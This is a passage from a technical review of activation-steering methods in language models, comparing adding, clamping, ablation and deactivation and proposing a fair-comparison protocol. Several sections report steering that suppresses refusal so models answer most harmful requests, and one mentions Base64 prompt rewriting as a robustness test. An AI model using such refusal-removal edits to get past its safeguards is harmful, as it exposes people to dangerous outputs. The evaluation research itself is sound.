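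Ablation and resetting did far better than adding on refusal, but no operation was best in every case. On bias, the three adding methods differed from each other more than ablation differed from resetting. Their ratios in Gemma ranged from −0.41 to 7.05, and the operation alone can't explain that spread, since all three methods add. The high ratios also reflect small side effects more than success, because every method closed less than 20% of the gap on bias.

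The next table shows how far other behaviours shifted, in percentage points, averaged over methods and models.

| Behaviour that shifted | Suppressing refusal | Reducing hallucination | Reducing bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviour, such as flattering the user | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Moral judgement | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Honesty and factual accuracy | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

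Siu and colleagues calculated total entanglement from squared shifts, and harmful changes made up 84% of it. The main exception was that honesty and factual accuracy mostly improved when the researchers suppressed refusal. The adding methods barely suppressed refusal, so most of the shifts in the refusal-suppression results probably came from ablation and resetting.

The direction of a shift could depend on the model or the vector. The political shifts under hallucination steering reached 28 points to the left and 25 to the right. In Llama, two adding methods meant to reduce invented facts had opposite effects on how often answers contradicted a supplied text.

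Siu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't identify the cause of the differences between methods from their data. The methods also differ in which layers and tokens they edit. Mean differences may suit refusal because it has a sharp boundary, while hallucination may need a broader direction. Editing fewer tokens may reduce the target effect and the side effects. Several of these explanations could be true at once.

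The limit on strength is another problem for the adding methods. Their vectors had length one and were multiplied by at most 3, whereas the Eiffel Tower experiment on the same Llama model needed a strength of about 8 before the tower began to appear. With a difference in means added, Llama answered 4% of the harmful validation prompts in Siu and colleagues' test and 95% of the harmful prompts in Abdullaev and colleagues' test. The prompts and judges differed, but probably not enough to explain the gap.

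### Two operations with the same kind of direction

Abdullaev and colleagues' baselines come closer to isolating the effect of the operation, because both adding and ablating used directions found by the same method. "Success" is the share of harmful requests the model answered, and "ability" is its average score on five short tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Ability, unsteered | Adding: success | Adding: ability | Ablation: success | Ablation: ability |
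|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 71.1 | 91.3% | 51.4 | 79.8% | 69.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0 | 95.2% | 60.9 | 91.3% | 65.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.8 | 74.0% | 53.6 | 83.7% | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 66.1 | 89.4% | 56.1 | 90.4% | 64.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.3 | 91.3% | 62.3 | 89.4% | 70.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 73.9 | 94.2% | 64.7 | 78.9% | 74.5 |

Adding lowered ability by 5 to 20 points, depending on the model, while ablation never lowered it by more than 2. The derivation predicts this difference if ordinary test questions have refusal readings near zero, because adding shifts them as much as it shifts a harmful request, while ablation has little to remove. It is harder to explain why adding lowered ability more in some models than in others. The cause could be the directions, the strengths or the models themselves.

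In four of the six models, adding also had a higher success rate than ablation, so the greater loss of ability there might simply reflect a stronger edit. This doesn't explain the results for Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B, where adding succeeded less often than ablation and still reduced ability more. But the comparison includes only one strength of adding per model, and a lower strength might have kept much of the success while reducing ability less.

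## Matching strengths for a fair comparison

Comparing operations more fairly than the refusal tests did requires a rule for when two edits count as equally strong. The choice of rule can change which operation looks better.

### Coefficients, clamp values and counts

When a steering vector is added, its strength is set by a coefficient that multiplies it, and that coefficient means little without the vector's length. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) searched for the best coefficient for four kinds of steering vector. In two Llama 2 models and a Qwen model, the best coefficient was 1 for contrastive activation addition and 20 for the other three kinds. In Gemma 7B, it was 1 for contrastive activation addition and 2 for the others. The multiplied vectors may still have been about equally long, since multiplying a vector of length 20 by 1 gives the same length as multiplying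 a vector of length 1 by 20.

Experimenters have expressed clamp values in raw units, in multiples of a feature's maximum reading, and relative to the gap between fast and slow speech. Deactivation has no comparable value to adjust, so experimenters can strengthen it only by switching off more units. They can weaken it by switching off fewer, or by multiplying activations by a factor between 0 and 1 instead.

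A coefficient doesn't always control the size of the edit either. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* measures the size of each edit and how far it moves the reading towards the wanted behaviour. In tests on honesty, both grew with the coefficient for ordinary adding, but the size of the edit stayed nearly constant for two other methods.

### One feature under three operations

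Suppose a feature's activation is 0 on 90% of tokens and 5 on the other 10%, so its average is 0.5. Its decoder vector has length one. The feature's level is the amount of that vector in the residual stream after the edit.

Adding 4 pushes every token by 4. Clamping at c pushes 90% of tokens by c and the rest by c − 5. The root-mean-square (RMS) size averages the squares of the pushes and takes the square root. For the clamp, it satisfies

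RMS² = 0.9c² + 0.1(c − 5)² = c² − c + 2.5

This equals 4² when c is about 4.21. To match the average level that adding reaches, the clamp has to be at 4.5 instead.

| Edit | Push at reading 0 | Push at reading 5 | RMS size | Average new level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 4 | +4 | +4 | 4.00 | 4.50 |
| Clamping at 4.21 | +4.21 | −0.79 | 4.00 | 4.21 |
| Clamping at 4.5 | +4.5 | −0.5 | 4.27 | 4.50 |
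| Deactivation | 0 | −5 | 1.58 | 0 |

The two clamp values are close because the feature is usually inactive. But at tokens where the concept is present, adding raises the feature's activation to 9, while either clamp lowers it slightly. Neither average shows this difference.

Deactivating one feature produces an edit of size 1.58, and the experimenter can only make it larger by deactivating more features. With n such features whose decoder vectors are perpendicular, the size is √(2.5n), so it takes seven of them to exceed 4. That edit removes seven concepts, which is hardly comparable to strengthening one.

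Subtraction can match deactivation in the size of the change or in the resulting average level, but not both. Adding −1.58 makes a change of the same size but lowers the average level to −1.08. Adding −0.5 brings the average level to zero, as deactivation does, but the change is about a third of the size and leaves a level of 4.5 wherever the concept was present.

The sizes of matched interventions can also diverge as the model writes. Suppose steering works so well that the feature would have a value of 5 on half of the tokens in the answer. Adding still has a size of 4, but the clamp at 4.21 falls to 3.03 and deactivation rises to 3.54. The feature's average level is now 6.5 under adding and 4.21 under the clamp.

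### Six ways to match

| Rule | What it holds fixed | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the edit | RMS length of the change in activations | Which tokens and concepts the change affects |
| Level reached | Average reading after the edit | How far each token had to move |
| Angle turned | Angle between the old and new activations | Changes in length, and where the turn leads |
| Output change | Average shift in next-word probabilities on neutral text | Shifts on the prompts that matter |
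| Target effect | Change in the intended behaviour | How much stronger each method could go |
| Best setting | Each method's own highest score | Unequal effects and unequal effort in tuning |

Matching by size treats equally large pushes as equally disruptive in every direction, although earlier experiments found that models tolerate some directions better than others. Matching by level can treat edits of very different sizes as equal. Nguyen and colleagues fix the activation's length and its final cosine with the target direction. On a globe with the target direction at the north pole, every permitted result therefore lies on one line of latitude. From a point on the equator, the nearest point at 30 degrees north is about half a radius away in a straight line, while the farthest point at that latitude is 1.93 radii away. Both have a cosine of 0.5 with the pole, but the second edit is nearly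 four times as large as the first.

Matching by angle accounts for the rescaling before each block. It is awkward for directional ablation, which always leaves the activation at right angles to the ablated direction, so the experimenter can't choose how far the activation turns.

### Equal size in practice

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STR*, matched edits by size. They replaced one MLP block with a transcoder, a network of sparse units that imitates the block's output, and trained it so that steering would damage the model's refusals less. They then made steering vectors for the transcoder's units and rescaled them so that the decoded edit was nominally as long as the edit in the original model. They used a coefficient of 2 throughout.

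The target was corrigibility, a preference for accepting correction, and the side effect was answering harmful requests. Yu and colleagues compare both models with the unsteered original model. The next table instead shows the change from each model's own unsteered score, in percentage points, for vectors trained only on the target.

| Model | Target, original | Target, replacement | Harmful answers, original | Harmful answers, replacement |
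|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +2.6 | +1.1 | +31.0 | +3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.6 | +5.5 | +3.2 | −0.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +8.9 | +5.9 | +24.1 | +1.8 |

Edits of equal nominal size did not have equal effects on the target. In both Gemma models, steering the replacement had a smaller effect, so some of the reduction in harmful answers may come from a weaker edit. In Llama, steering at the same nominal size lowered the target score in the original but raised it in the replacement.

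The real sizes also differed from the nominal ones, because units in the Gemma transcoders can't go below zero. Suppose a vector adds 3 to one unit and subtracts 4 from another, and the two units' output vectors are perpendicular. The vector's nominal length is 5, but if the second unit is already at zero, the real push is only 3. Yu and colleagues note that this clipping makes the push depend on the input.

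Their Llama transcoder has no clipping, so the comparison is cleaner. With contrastive activation addition, the original and the replacement reached similar target scores of 83.2% and 82.2%, but the model answered 25.8% of the harmful requests with the original and 14.4% with the replacement. The replacement therefore seems to reduce this side effect even without weaker steering.

### Fifteen per cent of the activation

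A common variant of matching by size sets the push to a fixed share of the activation's length. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) aimed for about 15%, which required a coefficient of 26 in Llama 3.2 3B and 20 in Llama 3.1 8B.

A strength of 20 is 15% of the usual activation length, so that length is about 133 if the directions have length one. The Eiffel Tower experiment on the same 8B model implies a usual length of about 19, five layers earlier. Activations get longer with depth, but probably not seven times longer in five layers. The two experiments may have averaged over different tokens. The first token's activation is extremely long, so including it would raise the average a great deal. Percentages are therefore comparable between papers only if the papers measure length in the same way.

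Pan and colleagues steered answers about climate towards one of four values, such as accuracy or social justice. Their directions for these values overlap heavily, with dot products of up to 0.87. Let D hold the directions, G = DᵀD their dot products, and w the change wanted along each one. Instead of adding Dw, they add

DG⁻¹w

which produces exactly the wanted change along every direction. If w asks for one value only, the readings of the other three stay the same.

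They scored each method by its net effect, which is the target effect minus spillover. The target effect here is how often a judge found more of the chosen value in the steered answer than in the unsteered one, with ties counted as half. Spillover is the average of the same figure for the other three values. On 200 questions, the correction raised the net effect from 5.9 to 14.0 points, mostly by lowering spillover from 49.4% to 42.9%. The target effect rose only from 55.2% to 56.8%, so this is close to a comparison at equal target effect, and it favours the correction.

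Equal coefficients can still give steering vectors of different lengths. A vector must be longer to produce a change along one direction and none along an overlapping one. The dot products Pan and colleagues report imply that DG⁻¹w is about 1.9 times as long as Dw on average, unless they rescaled it. Their smaller sweep, on 20 questions, shows why this difference in length matters.

| Coefficient | Net effect, uncorrected | Net effect, corrected |
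|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.6 | +6.7 |
| 20 | +1.0 | +13.3 |
| 26 | +4.4 | +10.4 |
| 35 | +7.1 | +24.8 |
| 45 | +11.7 | +32.7 |

With pushes of equal length, the correction would gain only a few points, compared with the 12 it appears to gain when both methods use a coefficient of 20. A corrected push at 20 would be about as long as an uncorrected one at 38, and the uncorrected method scored 7.1 at 35 and 11.7 at 45. A gain of a few points is smaller than the 10-point swings that Pan and colleagues attribute to noise in this sweep.

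### Equal change in output probabilities

All the rules so far measure activations. An experimenter can instead measure how much the edit changes the model's predictions, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P gives the unsteered probability of each possible next word t and Q the steered one, the divergence is

KL = Σ P(t) log(P(t) / Q(t))

It is zero when the two agree. If steering changes the probabilities of two words from 50% each to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.51, using natural logarithms. For a small push of strength α,

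KL ≈ ½ α² Var(s)

where s is how fast the push raises each word's score, and the variance weights words by their unsteered probability. Doubling a small push therefore quadruples the divergence, while a push that raises every word's score equally has no effect.

*Neural Procedural Memory* (2026), which steers agents with vectors made from past experience, uses the largest candidate strength that keeps the divergence below a threshold. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025), which shortens a model's written reasoning, also limits strength by bounding the divergence. Because the divergence is measured on outputs, this rule can put a coefficient, a clamp value and a count of deactivated units on one scale.

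The comparison depends heavily on the choice of text. On neutral text where a sparse feature never activates, deactivating it causes no divergence. An experimenter could deactivate a hundred such features and stay within the limit, while adding would count toward the limit at every token. Matching on neutral text therefore holds one kind of side effect fixed and lets the target effect vary. That suits someone who mainly wants to protect ordinary answers, but it provides little information about the prompts where the edit is supposed to work.

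An average can also hide a brief, large change. *Steering Externalities* (2026) measured the divergence token by token after steering Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B towards compliance or towards answers in JSON, a data format. The divergence was largest in the first few tokens of the answer, especially for harmful requests, and then quickly settled. Those first tokens often determine whether a model refuses. If the divergence is 2 on five tokens and 0.05 on the next 195, the average is only about 0.10, even though the edit may have changed the whole answer.

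### Equal target effect and best settings

The most direct way to compare side effects is to adjust the strength of each method until they all change the target behaviour by the same amount, as the speech experiments did with speaking rate. This requires a good measure of the target behaviour but no common unit of strength, and it fails if one method can't produce that much change.

More often, comparisons use each method's own best setting. The large comparison of adding and clamping in two Gemma models did this for every concept, while the Eiffel Tower experiment reused the setting tuned for adding. Comparing best settings helps show which method to use in practice, but extra tuning can give a method an advantage. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) presents a way of finding a direction that, when fully tuned, beat every other activation method in all 12 tests.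 With one setting held fixed across tests, it won 11, and with two fixed, it won 10. Its lead therefore depends little on tuning these settings, which few comparisons check.

Ding and colleagues use best settings to imitate ordinary use, in which nobody retunes a model for each prompt. They choose one coefficient per method on separate calibration questions and keep it for all later tests. Each method then faces three gates, with these main thresholds:

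- Control: the average probability of the wanted answer must be at least 0.70 and must have risen by at least 0.15.
- Ability: accuracy on general tests must not fall by more than 2 points.
- Robustness: at least 80% of the control must survive every change to the prompt, including rewriting the question in Base64, a text encoding.

The refusal results cover eight combinations of four models and two adding methods. None passed the control gate, and only one passed the robustness gate. Contrastive activation addition passed the ability gate in all four models, while ITI, which here takes its direction from a trained classifier, failed it in all four.

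The selection rule disadvantages some methods because it picks the coefficient that gives the most control and ignores any loss of ability. A method whose control peaks at a high strength may fail the ability gate even if it would have passed at a slightly lower strength. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that a single setting does not capture the trade-off across strengths.

In one case, the best settings for contrastive activation addition and ITI happened to have equal target effects. Both methods raised the average probability of the refusing answer in Llama 2 7B Chat from 0.65 to 0.77, but ability rose by 1.5 points with contrastive activation addition and fell by 11.3 with ITI. This comparison is stronger evidence of a difference in side effects than the gates provide.

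### SteerScope: whole curves instead of single points

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a test suite, SteerScope, to measure 23 methods across their usual ranges of strength, and plots side effects against the target effect. These ranges run from 0.2 to 5 for most adding methods, from 1 to 200 for a scaling method and up to 500 for another, so using the same number for every method would not make the comparison fair.

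They used the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B and edited layer 20 for methods that work at a single layer. The main task was to bring one of 500 concepts into answers to everyday instructions. There were 15 metrics, one of which scores the target concept from 0 to 2. Eleven measure side effects: relevance, fluency, knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, following exact instructions, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. The other three measure how well steering carries over to other languages and how much it depends on the training examples.

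For each side effect, Yang and colleagues subtract the steered score from the unsteered one, reverse the sign where lower is better, and divide by the metric's range. They average the eleven results to get the composite side effect, so a value of 0.10 means an average loss of 10% of a metric's range.

No activation method on either model expressed the concept more strongly than a written prompt without also having a larger composite side effect. A-PSR, a trained method that adds at all layers with a strength that varies by token, came closest. It raised the concept score by 1.20 in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger one, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12.

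A-PSR still expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did, and users can adjust its strength, whereas each prompting method gives only a single point. The next table shows scores for eight of the methods on Gemma 2 9B at their chosen strengths, for 50 concepts and English prompts. All three scores run from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
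| Prompt written for the concept | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| LoReFT, learned edits at four layers | 1.23 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Adding a difference in means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Adding a feature's decoder vector | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Rotating towards a direction | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Scaling ten selected units (AUSteer) | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Adding a random difference | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

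Adding a difference in means reduced relevance about as much as LoReFT did, but the output expressed the concept less than half as strongly. Across the suite, trained methods generally had better trade-offs than directions taken from averages or sparse autoencoders.

The composite weights all eleven metrics equally, so Yang and colleagues also tried three kinds of random weighting, with a million draws of each. They checked how often no other method had both a stronger target effect and a smaller composite side effect than the prompt. When all possible weightings were equally likely, this held in 99.8% of draws for the smaller model and 99.9% for the larger. When a few metrics had most of the weight, it held in 89% and 92%. The result is solid for someone who cares about many side effects but less so for someone who cares about only one or two.

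Some weak pushes improved scores on unrelated tests. On a test of general knowledge, reversing the direction removed these gains or turned them into losses. So the gains came from the direction of the push, because if any slight disturbance helped, the reversed push would have helped too.

Of the three operations, SteerScope properly covers only adding. Many of its methods add a vector, including the sparse-autoencoder ones, which add a feature's decoder vector. None clamps a feature, deactivates neurons or ablates a direction. LoReFT is the closest to clamping because it replaces the activation's values in a small learned subspace, but it computes the new values from the activation instead of fixing them. SteerScope therefore shows that adding has not beaten prompting at introducing concepts, but how clamping would perform on the same curves is unknown. Deactivation could not do well in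 this test, which measures only increases in a concept.

### A protocol for comparing the three operations

No published experiment compares adding, clamping and deactivation along matched curves. One that did so would need the following steps.

1. **Edit the same thing in the same place.** All three operations should write the same vector at the same layer and tokens, and every run with a sparse autoencoder should add back the reconstruction error. The experimenter should report each edit's RMS size and the level it reaches, both on fixed text and on the steered answers, since the two can drift apart. The very long first token needs separate treatment.

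2. **Measure whole curves.** Adding and clamping should run from no visible effect to broken text. Deactivation can run from a factor of 1 down to 0 for one unit, and then on to larger groups. Experimenters should mark where the curve passes from a single unit to a group, because the edit then affects more concepts.

3. **Compare side effects at equal target effect.** If adding costs 2 points of ability when it removes 40% of a behaviour and 6 points when it removes 60%, it costs about 4 points at 50%. The experimenter can read clamping and deactivation off their own curves at 50% too. If a method never gets that far, the report should give its maximum instead of an estimate beyond the curve.

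4. **Include random controls of equal size.** SteerScope's control divides the training examples at random and adds the difference between the two averages. Such a difference tends to be short, so unless the experimenter rescales it, the control tests a smaller push than the real vector. For deactivation, a fair control switches off equally many random units with similar activations, because silencing units that are nearly always at zero proves nothing.

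5. **Choose strengths on prompts that the final test doesn't use.** Yang and colleagues admit that choosing a strength on the evaluation prompts may make results look too good. Pan and colleagues' sweep on the 8B model suggests how large this effect can be. One corrected method had a net effect of 12.5 points at a coefficient of 20, but about zero at 15 and 25, on 20 questions and two values. With 100 questions and all four values, the same setting gave 6.0. The final prompts should also include some unlike those used for tuning. When Yang and colleagues took settings chosen in English and tested the smaller Gemma in four other languages, adding a difference in means expressed the concept just as strongly, but the loss of relevance rose from 0.27 to 0.61.

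6. **Test inducing and suppressing separately.** To introduce a concept, the candidates are adding, a high clamp and a floor. To remove one, they are subtracting, a clamp at zero or at a reference level, a ceiling, and deactivation. Ranking deactivation against a clamp at zero makes sense only if they act on different units, such as a feature and a group of neurons.
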